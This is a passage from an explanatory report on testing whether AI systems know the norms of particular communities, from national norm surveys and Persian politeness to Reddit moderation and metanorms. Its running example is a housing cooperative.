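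This defence is plausible for belching in a lift, where few people privately disagree with the standard, but weaker where opinion is divided. Research on pluralistic ignorance, such as the studies of student drinking, also weakens it. *Whose Norms?*, a study with participants from five countries, avoids the problem by asking separately what the participant would personally do in each scenario and what most people would consider appropriate.

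A better response is to give models and people the same task, as Strimling and colleagues recommended and their group has since done. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) compares six models with 320 people who also estimated the American averages for the 555 scenarios. The models clearly outperformed the average person, so the difference in tasks doesn't fully explain their advantage. But this is a weaker claim than beating at least 96% of people. Many participants estimated badly because they gave extreme, right-or-wrong answers even when asked for a population average.

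In the same study, accuracy improved dramatically when the researchers averaged people's estimates, because individuals made different mistakes that largely cancelled out. Averaging several models' estimates helped little because the models shared their mistakes. Combining people with models worked better than using either alone. For a community that can already survey its members, this suggests using a model's estimates to supplement the survey rather than replace it.

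Models estimate averages well, possibly because they learn from text by many people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* assumes that the more often people endorse a statement in that text, the more likely a model is to accept it. If so, a model's answer resembles an informal poll of everyone who has written about the subject. Such a poll should work well for norms that many people have described, but badly for norms that few have described.

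### The same kind of test in 90 societies

Strimling and colleagues tested only American norms and warned that models might do worse elsewhere. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested this on GPT-5 and three later models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared the models' estimates with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). Respondents rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and each model estimated the average ratings for every society.

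A model can misjudge the size or the direction of differences between societies. Suppose people in three countries rate kissing in a park at 1, 0 and −1. A model that estimates 0.4, 0 and −0.4 gets the direction right but makes the differences too small. One that estimates −1, 0 and 1 gets the size right but reverses the direction.

The models did poorly on both counts. On average, the differences they estimated were 43% to 49% as large as those the survey measured. To assess the pattern, the researchers correlated estimated and measured ratings across societies for each scenario. The average correlation ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' replies raised the range only to 0.26 to 0.40.

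These results are compatible with the good results for the United States. Laughing is more acceptable at a party than at a funeral in most places, so a model that knew a good deal about norms in general but nothing about how countries differ could give the same 150 answers for every country and still get much of the ranking right within each one. The four models did better than that, but they were still far less accurate across societies than within them.

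Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models reproduced the measured difference between the two countries, whether the researchers asked in English or in Arabic. In a wider trial covering 16 societies, the models understated the differences between societies. Asking in the language of the local survey removed 22% to 69% of this shortfall, depending on the model, but improved the average correlation by at most 0.12.

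The researchers also asked for ratings without naming a society. Three of the four models then gave answers closest to their answers for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. The answers matched Americans' own survey responses less closely, with the United States ranking between 4th and 24th out of 90. A model given no information about a community may fall back on its own picture of American norms, which is somewhat inaccurate. Similarly, in a study of moral values that the psychology news site PsyPost reported in May 2026, models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western cultures.

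The 90-society result has several limitations. The survey used convenience samples, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students, although asking GPT-5 about students in particular barely improved its accuracy. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 can reason step by step before replying but answered without doing so, which may have lowered their scores. All four models now have successors, though newer models may not score higher. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5 but scored slightly lower on both measures, although GPT-5 had reasoned before answering.

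### Norms that people write about, and norms they leave unmentioned

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. For GPT-5, the average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The ordering was much the same for all the models. They did best on behaviour that respondents tended to call vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies differ about each behaviour.

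Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss cultural differences over vulgar behaviour more openly, so the text that models learn from covers them better. A traveller's guide, for instance, is likely to warn about kissing in public but unlikely to mention how people feel about talking in a queue. Strimling and colleagues similarly think models overrate kissing at the movies because films and books show it so often.

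The explanation remains a guess, because none of these studies measured what the training text contains and 15 behaviours are a small sample. If it is correct, it would be bad news for small communities. Most of the housing cooperative's norms concern dull matters, such as where to pin a form, that hardly anyone would think worth describing to a stranger.

### Persian politeness

Rating an act is easier than responding properly in a conversation. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI systems can respond properly using taarof, an Iranian system of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean. A taxi driver may tell a passenger "be my guest", but the passenger should insist on paying. Thanking the driver warmly and leaving without paying would be a mistake, even if it sounds polite.

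Their test, TaarofBench, contains 450 role-play scenarios on 12 topics. Taarof is expected in about 70% of them and out of place in the rest, so a system cannot pass by refusing every offer. The researchers took the expected responses from academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers reviewed them. GPT-4 graded whether each reply met the expectation, and its grades matched those of human markers on 94% of a sample of 50. The researchers also gave 30 scenarios to three groups of 11 people. One group was made up of heritage speakers, who have a family connection to the language but usually grew up elsewhere.

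| | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The native speakers' 81.8% is only a rough human ceiling because it comes from 11 people. The models performed about as well as the non-Iranians. A general measure of politeness would not have revealed the problem. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from one model, Llama 3, as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of those replies met Iranian expectations.

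The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 and a version of Llama 3 with extra training in Persian. All are much older than the models in the 90-society study, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Gohari Sadr and colleagues' findings about why the models failed are likely to stay relevant for longer. When they put the scenarios in Persian instead of English, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% where taarof was expected, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. Showing Llama 3 twelve worked examples raised its score from 37.2% to 57.6%, and further training on pairs of good and bad replies raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score.

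The models apparently knew more about taarof than their replies in English showed. A low score can therefore mean that the test failed to draw out what the system knows, and a tester should try using the community's own language and giving a few examples before concluding that the knowledge is missing. Changing the language helped more here than in the 90-society study, but the tasks and models were different, so the results don't conflict.

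Some of GPT-4o's correct answers rested on bad reasons. It met the expectation in 43.6% of scenarios when the other person was a woman, but in 30.9% of otherwise identical scenarios when that person was a man. It sometimes explained that men customarily pay, although the norm in question applied to everyone. A tester who marks only the answers would count such answers as successes. Asking for reasons on at least some questions would help catch them, although the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

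### What counts as reasonable

Some norms leave much to judgement. The usual example in law is the standard of reasonableness. A shop must clean up a spill within a reasonable time, but no rule sets the number of minutes.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 such questions. About half the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the other half gave the ideal amount. Each model received the first group's question 20 times, in the same words. Because neither the people nor the models had to predict an average, the comparison avoids the mismatch that affected the American ratings.

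Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, all at Duke University, conclude that the models did fairly well and that their answers were never wildly different from people's. That seems generous for at least one question. The median person thought that the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median answer from the models was 90. Other gaps were smaller:

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
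|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Length of a ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

All of these differences favour governments or companies. The researchers are more confident about the lean towards government than the one towards companies, because some of the business questions gave ambiguous results. They also found that the models' answers were slightly closer to men's than to women's, and slightly closer to those of people who were white, over 45 or university graduates than to those of others.

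The models' answers also varied much less than people's did. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, most models answered 24 hours nearly every time. The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions, mostly because the models' answers clustered. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a flexible standard like a fixed rule. In a community where some members think a day's notice is fine and others want a week, a system like this could confidently give the typical answer while missing that people disagree.

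Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, reports more favourable results. He repeated three published experiments on negligence, consent and contract interpretation, with models in place of the human participants. Patel and colleagues regard his results as initial evidence that models share some of the concepts people use in legal decisions. A model could share those concepts, and so react to the same details of a case as people do, but still settle on a different number of days.

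### What a pass proves about a particular community

A system that passes tests like these can recognize norms that many people have described. This is useful to a community because many of its unwritten expectations are shared across the wider society. The mover who walks around the vase is following such a norm, and a current model would very probably recognize it. The tests are also easy to run, since published ratings already exist, and a system that fails them is unlikely to do better on subtler norms.

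But a pass doesn't show whether a system can recognise how a particular group's norms differ from those of the society around it. Suppose a tester writes 40 vignettes about the housing cooperative. In 34 of them, most residents give the same answer as people in any similar building would, for example that nobody should leave rubbish on the stairs. The other six depend on the cooperative's own norms, such as the copy in the laundry room. A system that can apply only the general norms could get all 34 right, guess one of the six correctly, and score 35 out of 40, or 88%. That score would make the system look close to competent, although it had learned almost nothing about the cooperative.

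The tester can score the six vignettes separately to avoid being misled. To identify them, she can give all the vignettes to residents of other buildings and pick out those where the majority view differs from the cooperative's. Gohari Sadr and colleagues' non-Iranian participants played this role, and their score of 42.3% shows how well an outsider can do with general good manners. The tester can also ask the system every question twice, once with a description of the cooperative and once about an unnamed building. If the answers are nearly identical, the system is relying on a default.

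Even a very capable system could not know about the laundry room without any information about the cooperative. So a fair test of the six vignettes has to give the system some information about how the residents behave.

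## Testing whether a system can learn one community's norms by observing it

A tester can give an AI system a record of what a community's members do and how others respond, without stating the norms, and check what it learns. The main difficulty is that members of any community share habits as well as norms, and a record of their behaviour mixes the two.

### Telling a norm from the habits around it

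Suppose that most applicants to the housing cooperative's repair fund do three things. They pin a handwritten copy of the form in the laundry room, attach a photograph of the damage, and send the form on a Sunday evening. Only the copy is a norm. The photograph and the Sunday evening are habits, and nobody minds if an applicant drops them. A system sees six applications:

| Application | Copy in laundry room | Photograph | Sent on Sunday | Committee's response |
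|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paid without queries |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paid without queries |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paid without queries |
| 4 | No | No | No | Raised queries |
| 5 | No | No | No | Raised queries |
| 6 | Yes | No | No | Paid without queries |

The first five applications fit seven possible rules, since the committee might require any one of the three behaviours, any two, or all three. The sixth application leaves only the rule requiring just the copy, because the committee paid without queries although the form had no photograph and arrived on a weekday.

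A penalty would have been less informative. Suppose the sixth applicant had attached a photograph and sent the form on a Sunday but had not pinned up a copy, and the committee had raised queries. The system could conclude that the copy mattered, but not whether the photograph and the Sunday mattered as well, so four rules would still fit. The most useful observation is of someone who skips the habits without penalty. A log of penalties leaves such cases out, so a tester should also give the system the applications that drew no queries.

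Real committees also overlook things. Suppose this one ignores one breach in five but never queries a proper application, and the system starts by treating all seven rules as equally likely. The sixth application then raises the probability of the correct rule from 14% to only 45%, because the committee may have overlooked the missing photograph. A second case like it raises the probability to 81%, and a third to 95%. If the committee ignored 60% of breaches, which is how often the raters surveyed by Rai and colleagues expected strangers to do nothing, the system would need ten such cases before the probability passed 95%.

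### A debate with a hidden rule

Wynn and colleagues give language models a problem of this kind. Three models debate difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a standard set of exam-style problems. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano are established members of a small community and follow its norm. The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google.

The researchers used 48 silly norms, so that a newcomer could not know them from its training. Some came from an existing test of how well models follow instructions. For example, a message had to include a smiley, have fewer than 30 words, or use the word "true" exactly twice. Others used invented words, such as a norm that a message must begin with "gramblix" or use "drendal" in place of every "and".

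For each question, every model first gives an answer with its reasoning and then revises it over three rounds. The newcomer begins by watching the other two and takes part increasingly often over 50 questions. The others share their reasoning if the newcomer's latest message follows the norm, and otherwise reply only "No response." Learning the norm benefits the newcomer because its answers improve considerably when it can read the others' reasoning.

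The simplest version of the newcomer had only a memory of the last ten debates. It largely failed to follow the norms, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model from Anthropic. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%, well below the accuracy in a comparison run where the others shared their reasoning regardless of what the newcomer wrote.

This failure is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the newcomer was told to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others stopped engaging, but not that a norm existed. The baseline therefore tested both whether a model would suspect a hidden rule and whether it could work one out. A community can tell its system that unwritten norms exist. Testers should try both with and without that hint, since a system that needs it may miss a new norm that nobody thinks to mention.

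### Four added components

Wynn and colleagues then gave the newcomer a "normative module", a separate component that edits each draft to fit the norm before the newcomer sends it. They compare this to earlier work on "shielding", in which a separate component corrects a learning system's unsafe actions. The designers of a shield usually specify what is unsafe beforehand, whereas these modules have to infer the norm. The researchers tried four designs:

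- **Direct Edit** rewrites the draft to match transcripts of the established members, without ever stating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to follow that description.
- **Contrastive** compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that the members refused to answer, and looks for the difference.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps notes on what the newcomer believes the norm to be and what each member seems to believe, and revises them after every debate.

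The modules helped substantially, but the results depended heavily on which model ran inside them. The table shows the share of the newcomer's messages that followed the norm.

| Model inside the module | Average over modules | Infer + Edit only | Norms needing one insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5% | 63.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8% | 5.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 34.5% | 11.9% | 46.7% |

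Direct Edit did best, at 61.4%, although it never identifies a rule. More elaborate reasoning about other minds added little. In a side experiment with six norms and Qwen3 8B, the Theory of Mind module scored 20.0%. Having it also estimate what the members thought of the newcomer raised the score to 21.1% but required 40% more model calls per update.

Some of the failures were probably in applying the norm rather than learning it. Messages followed norms about inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase 61% of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17% of the time. They followed the "drendal" norm, which requires a writer to monitor every sentence, 15% of the time. A system might learn such a rule and still make mistakes in applying it. A tester can distinguish these two kinds of failure by asking the system to state the norm as well as follow it.

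Other results are hard to explain by the difficulty of the norm. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. Wynn and colleagues suggest that how models break words into pieces, or which examples a model happened to see, may matter as much as a norm's complexity. The Contrastive module's editing instructions specified plain text with no special characters, even though a third of the norms required a symbol or an emoji, which may explain some of its zero scores. The paper also gives conflicting rates for some norms, such as 79% in one place and 55% in another for including a check mark, so the figures for single norms are best treated as rough.

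### Copying habits along with the norm

In the next experiment, the established members also had habits that nobody enforced. For example, one might write everything in lower case and the other might use exclamation marks everywhere. Wynn and colleagues measured how often the newcomer copied any of these habits. Psychologists call this kind of copying over-imitation in people.

The modules that followed the norm more often also copied the habits more often. Many of the models copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The two modules that attend to sanctions, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied habits somewhat less. In one run, where the norm was to include a lightning bolt, the Theory of Mind module identified the norm correctly but also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required. In another run, where the norm was a star, the Contrastive module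 gave "velmish" as the norm instead.

The Theory of Mind result is stronger evidence than the Direct Edit result. The Theory of Mind instructions were to look for what every member did and the newcomer did not, which should have ruled out a habit peculiar to one member. The Direct Edit instructions were to make the draft consistent with the members' patterns of communication, so a model that copied their habits was doing as it was told. The measure also makes copying look more common than norm-following, because copying any one of several habits counts, while there is only one norm to follow.

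Wynn and colleagues then made copying the members' habits use up space the newcomer needed. They limited its messages to 200 words and told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. They also gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet and setting out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that understood which behaviour mattered would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. Instead, accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly all the modules and models. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than half whichever module it ran in.

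The researchers conclude that what first looked like learning a norm was indiscriminate imitation. This is reasonable, but the word limit may explain part of the loss, since a short reply leaves less room to work through a hard question. A run with the same limit but without the habits that hurt performance would show how much of the loss comes from the limit.

Children also over-imitate, often because they take an adult's pointless action to be a norm, but they do so selectively. Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Stefanie Keupp and others found that preschool children copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying meant giving up something they wanted. The comparison is only suggestive, because the children and the models did different tasks. A child who skips a pointless step to keep something she wants has an easier problem than a model that must fit an answer, a norm and its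 reasoning into 200 words.

The experiment has other limits. The newcomer was a small model, all the norms concerned wording or layout, and every question came from one set. The community had only two members, both language models that always enforced the norm. Stronger models may do better, particularly at the counting, and a resident of the cooperative would give more clues than "No response." But she would be less consistent, and her norms would be harder to recognise than a rule requiring an emoji. The result is a good reason to test for over-imitation, but it is weak evidence of how a particular current model will score.

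### How many people make a rule

Observers can also learn from how many people do something. Zhao, Baron and Hamlin (2016), in *Using Behavioral Consensus to Learn about Social Conventions in Early Childhood*, found that between the ages of two and five, children become more sensitive to whether people behave the same way, though in some contexts they preferred to learn from the person who behaved differently. This does not establish how large a majority has to be before a learner treats its behaviour as a rule.

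The linguist Charles Yang has proposed an answer for language. English-speaking children learn to add "-ed" for the past tense although many verbs are irregular, so they must tolerate some exceptions. Yang's tolerance principle is that a learner adopts a rule covering N cases if the number of exceptions is no more than N divided by the natural logarithm of N. Penn Today's *The math of fitting in* (July 2026) reports that Yang and his colleagues have now applied this formula to social conventions. For the cooperative, it would work like this:

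| Applicants observed (N) | N ÷ ln N | Exceptions tolerated | Applicants who must pin up a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.8 | 3 | 5 (63%) |
| 12 | 4.8 | 4 | 8 (67%) |
| 20 | 6.7 | 6 | 14 (70%) |
| 60 | 14.7 | 14 | 46 (77%) |

A newcomer who had watched 20 applicants would therefore treat pinning up a copy as a rule if 14 of them did it, but not if 13 did. Penn Today says exceptions must be very rare, which is misleading for small groups, where the formula allows a third or more. A newcomer who has seen fewer cases needs a smaller majority to conclude that there is a rule.

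*Simple threshold captures social learning conventions* compares the tolerance principle with two standard theories of how people learn conventions. These hold that people either imitate what they have seen or work out which behaviour is most likely to match other people's. In experiments where people in a network tried to match one another's behaviour, participants fitted neither theory well. Their choices varied until they had learned enough about each other to cross a threshold, and then stabilised. In a further experiment with pairs of people and controlled amounts of noise, the tolerance principle reproduced participants' learning rates better than any rival model.

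Even for language, it isn't settled whether the formula holds. *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It* reports an experiment in which people learned invented suffixes. One group learned eight words, four with each suffix. The formula allows only three exceptions in eight cases, and each suffix had four, so it predicts that neither would become a rule. The learners' behaviour did not match that prediction.

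Who meets whom also affects what an observer would see. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), Centola and Baronchelli had groups of people try to coordinate on a convention. When they connected 24 people in a random network, clusters with rival conventions persisted after 25 rounds, and coordination never rose above 75%. A system that observed only one floor of a building might learn that floor's convention and mistake it for the whole building's.

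The formula has an important gap as a human yardstick here, because it is based only on how many people do something, not on whether anyone minds when they don't. If 15 of 20 applicants pinned up a copy, attached a photograph and sent the form on a Sunday, all three behaviours would pass the threshold. People who learned this way would over-imitate too. The experiments concern conventions, where the aim is to match other people, so learners mostly need to know what the majority does. To learn a social norm, they also need to know how others respond to exceptions.

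### What moderators remove

Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums called subreddits, has a large record of such responses. Volunteer moderators remove posts and comments that break their forum's rules or norms, and each removal is a sanction. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, summarise earlier research by Chandrasekharan and colleagues, which found norms at three levels. Macro norms apply across the site, meso norms in groups of subreddits, and micro norms in a single subreddit. Micro norms are the closest equivalent to the laundry-room copy, and a model's general knowledge is least likely to cover them.

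In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tried to recover these hidden criteria from past removals. They used about 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits between May 2016 and March 2017. For 97 of the subreddits, they combined removed comments with an equal number that moderators had left up.

They then trained a separate model on each subreddit. During training, the model splits a comment at random into two parts, scores each part separately, and combines the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. This teaches it to score short phrases as well as whole comments. The researchers could then give the same phrase to the models for different subreddits and see where it was most strongly associated with removal.

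The table compares this approach with others. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed with the share of removed comments that the system flagged. AUC is the probability that a system ranks a removed comment above one that moderators kept, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| System | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the subreddit's own removals | 0.81 | 0.90 |
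| Phrase-scoring model, trained on the same removals | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| BERT, trained on many subreddits together | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, given its official rules too | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT, given neither | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Although BERT is a much older and smaller language model than ChatGPT, it did better after learning from each subreddit's own record. ChatGPT's scores were also poor in absolute terms. For comparison, a system that flags every comment gets an F1 of 0.67 when moderators have removed half the comments in a sample.

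Most of what BERT learned applied across subreddits. Training it on many subreddits together was enough to reach an F1 of 0.73, and Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of violations are widely recognised kinds of bad behaviour, such as incivility and spam. Scores also varied widely between forums, which the averages don't show. On r/fantasyfootball, BERT scored 0.82, while ChatGPT scored 0.32 when given the forum's name and 0.48 when given its rules.

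According to the prompts that Kim and colleagues publish, they asked ChatGPT two different questions. When they gave it only the forum's name, they asked it to predict whether moderators would delete the comment. When they gave it the rules, they asked whether the rules prohibited the comment. The second question is about the rules in form, but the answer key recorded the rules in use, so the overall averages don't show that written rules are useless.

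Some of the extracted phrases plausibly reflect local norms. On r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" predicted removal, apparently because the forum bans threads about a member's own team. On r/Games, the names of certain games and companies predicted removal, and the researchers found that many of those comments criticised game companies. An outsider would not expect that from a general rule about civility or quality. On r/politics, "do you speak english" strongly predicted removal because users wrote it to accuse one another of being Russian spies. A system trained on this record would have learned a sensitivity from 2016 that may since have faded.

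The trained models also over-generalised, much as Wynn and colleagues' newcomer did. Moderators often remove complaints about moderators, so the word "mod" predicts removal in many subreddits. Kim and colleagues generated 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without any criticism, and 16 of the 60 trained models flagged all 50. The researchers note that the artificial comments may have sounded unnatural. They also found that in 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that mentioned the word, so perhaps some forums do discourage any mention of moderators.

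The 90% figure needs correcting before anyone relies on it, because moderators remove only about 5% of comments on Reddit. If the figure comes from the balanced data, where half the comments had been removed, it corresponds to a real removal rate of about 32%, so most neutral mentions of a moderator might well stay up.

The same correction applies to the systems' scores. A system that catches 80% of removed comments and wrongly flags 20% of the others would have an F1 of 0.80 on balanced data. But in a typical sample of 1,000 comments, of which moderators remove 50, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 190, so fewer than one in five of its flags would be right.

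Moderators also rely on more than a comment's text. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed 110 moderators, who together oversaw more than 400 subreddits. Most said they regularly leave the queue of reported items to check the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier decisions. Kim and colleagues' data contained none of this, so their systems had less information than the moderators whose decisions they were predicting. A tester who builds a record from a forum's log should include that context wherever possible, because otherwise a system may score low only because the log was incomplete.

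### Advice that a forum would not give

A system can also recognise a situation as a community does and still respond differently. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) gathered 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a forum where people describe problems with their partners and readers vote on the replies. He compared advice from four models with the highest-voted substantial comment on each post. His "leave ratio" uses word lists to measure how far the advice leans towards ending the relationship.

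| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 posts where commenters largely agreed on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Top-voted comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The models used terms such as "red flags" about as often as the commenters did, but they told people to leave much less often and tended to recommend conversation, reflection or counselling instead. A failure to recognize harm doesn't seem to explain this difference. On the 891 posts that all four models separately classified as describing a harmful situation, the leave ratio of their advice was 0.39, against 0.64 for the forum. On posts that no model classified as harmful, the models' ratio was 0.28.

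Van Nuenen describes the models' caution as uniform and notes that the gap grew as commenters agreed more. Part of that growth arose because he selected posts where commenters used the language of leaving, which guaranteed a high human score. The models' ratios also rose by 0.14 to 0.20 on these posts, so they responded to the difference between clear and unclear cases, though less than the forum did.

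These results describe default behaviour, since the models saw only the text of each post, with no mention of the forum, and had no chance to learn its norms. In a smaller test on 500 posts, van Nuenen asked them to reply as a commenter on the forum would. The gap in recommending an exit shrank by 38% and the gap in hedging by 48%, but the gap in giving explicit permission to act, where the models already lagged, grew by 77%. DeepSeek v3.2 imitated the forum's blunt style convincingly, while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. All four models were inexpensive, and larger ones may adapt better.

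A mismatch between a system's advice and a forum's is not necessarily a fault. Van Nuenen does not treat the forum's advice as correct, noting that votes reward bluntness and that advice to leave assumes the person has money and somewhere to go. A developer may have good reasons for making a model cautious about giving such advice. To find any mismatch, a tester should ask the system what members would advise and, separately, what the system itself would advise. If the answers differ, the community can decide whether it wants the system to change.

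### A test built from three versions of one record

The cooperative could test for over-imitation in a way that also prevents a system from succeeding by general knowledge. The tester writes three versions of the same record of applications. In all three, most applicants pin up a copy, attach a photograph and write on a Sunday, and a few do only one or two of these. The versions differ only in how the committee responds. It queries applications that nobody pinned up in the first version, those without a photograph in the second, and those written on other days in the third.

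A system that only counts how often each behaviour occurs will give the same answer for all three versions, so it will be right about only one. If the tester prepares ten different records of each version, a system that picks one behaviour at random will get about 10 of the 30 records right, and rarely more than 15.

The tester should then ask the system to advise a new applicant who is short of time. A system that tells her to do all three things would keep her out of trouble in every version, so it would get full marks on a test of norm-following alone. The tester therefore also needs to count the unnecessary steps it recommends. In a small building the extra photograph does little harm, but a system with a say in the repair fund might start marking down applicants who left it out, turning a habit into a rule no resident asked for.

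Finally, the tester can show the system only the first five applications in the table above and ask which further case would best help it identify the rule. A good answer is an applicant who pinned up a copy and did nothing else. A system that instead states one rule is guessing, because seven rules fit the evidence, and a resident who relied on its answer would have no warning of this.

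## Testing knowledge of relationships, influence and who may object

A decision can respect all of a community's norms and still fail because nobody consulted the right person. Suppose the housing cooperative's repair committee closes the laundry room for two weeks to replace a corroded pipe. It follows the bylaws, gives plenty of notice and pins up the estimate. But it hasn't spoken to the retired plumber who has looked after that pipe for years, and within days half the residents believe the work is unnecessary. An AI system that knew every norm could make the same mistake. To avoid it, the system would need to know whose advice people follow, who can stop a decision, and whom the community considers entitled to complain.

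### Who responds when someone breaks a norm

Metanorms, the norms about how to respond to a breach, determine who may complain. Rai and colleagues tested models on these norms using 450 short descriptions of breaches, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work. Each of 871 raters judged three descriptions, choosing from eight responses: doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person verbally, confronting them physically, informing an authority, staying away, praising and celebrating. Raters said what observers at three social distances would do and, separately, what those observers should do, which follows Bicchieri's distinction between empirical and normative expectations.

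| Observer | Raters expected no response | Raters expected a confrontation |
|---|---|---|
| Family and close friends | 22% | 35% |
| Coworkers, acquaintances and distant friends | 38% | 12.5% |
| Strangers | 60% | 8% |

People expect those closest to the offender to speak up, whereas a stranger who did so might be breaking a norm too. Raters also expected observers to gossip but did not think they should. So a committee that hears no complaints can't assume that nobody minds, because the people who mind may feel it isn't their place to say so.

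The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors, and to three smaller models that anyone can download and run. The models predicted punishment, mostly gossip and verbal confrontation, where people expected none. The smaller models overpredicted gossip among coworkers and acquaintances by as much as 66%. When the researchers asked what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip to open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The three larger models and one of the smaller ones did take some account of social distance, choosing "do nothing" more often for strangers.

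The models also underestimated a gentler reaction, which is shame or guilt among family and close friends. Raters expected it about 19% of the time, but the models predicted it only 4% to 11% of the time. Rai and colleagues note that relatives who feel implicated may mediate, compensate the injured person or speak privately to the offender. In the cooperative, a daughter might pay for the lift door her father damaged. A system that predicts only condemnation could refer the matter to the committee before she has had a chance to settle it, and residents who consulted it might come to think their neighbours harsher than they are.

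The raters were predicting how people would react rather than reporting actual reactions. Rai and colleagues note that people often overestimate how much others enforce norms, so real communities may be more tolerant than the raters thought, and the models' errors may be larger than the study measured. The study covered only American norms, and the researchers did not try other wordings of their questions. A model with information about a particular community might do better.

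### Similar scores, different mistakes

To score the models, Rai and colleagues grouped the eight responses into two, punishing and not punishing. As in the study of Reddit removals, the measure was F1, which combines precision (here, the share of predicted reactions that people also expected) with recall (the share of expected reactions that the model predicted). For what observers would do, the paper reports an average F1 of about 0.8 for close ties, 0.7 for weaker ties and 0.48 for strangers. Elsewhere it reports 0.69 and 0.56 for what seem to be the same close-tie and weaker-tie averages. The two sets of figures conflict, but scores fall with social distance in both. The models did worse at predicting what observers should do, averaging 0.62 for close ties and 0.46 for weaker ones.

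Some of this fall comes from how F1 is calculated. A rule that always predicted punishment would have an F1 of about 0.88 if 78% of close ties punished, 0.77 if 62% of weaker ties did, and 0.57 if 40% of strangers did. The comparison is rough because a few raters expected praise and these percentages describe individual answers rather than the majority view of each breach. Still, the models' averages do not clearly beat a rule that requires no social knowledge. A tester should calculate such a rule's score before treating a model's 0.8 as evidence of social knowledge.

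Two models with similar F1 scores can also make very different mistakes. Rai and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.5 with Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model from Meta, on predictions about strangers. The figures seem to concern whether a stranger would feel anger, contempt or disgust, rather than whether he would act on those feelings. The lower half of the table shows what the scores would mean for 100 breaches that people expected to anger a stranger.

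| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Angry reactions predicted, out of 100 | 73 | 96 |
| Angry reactions missed | 27 | 4 |
| False alarms | 18 | 43 |

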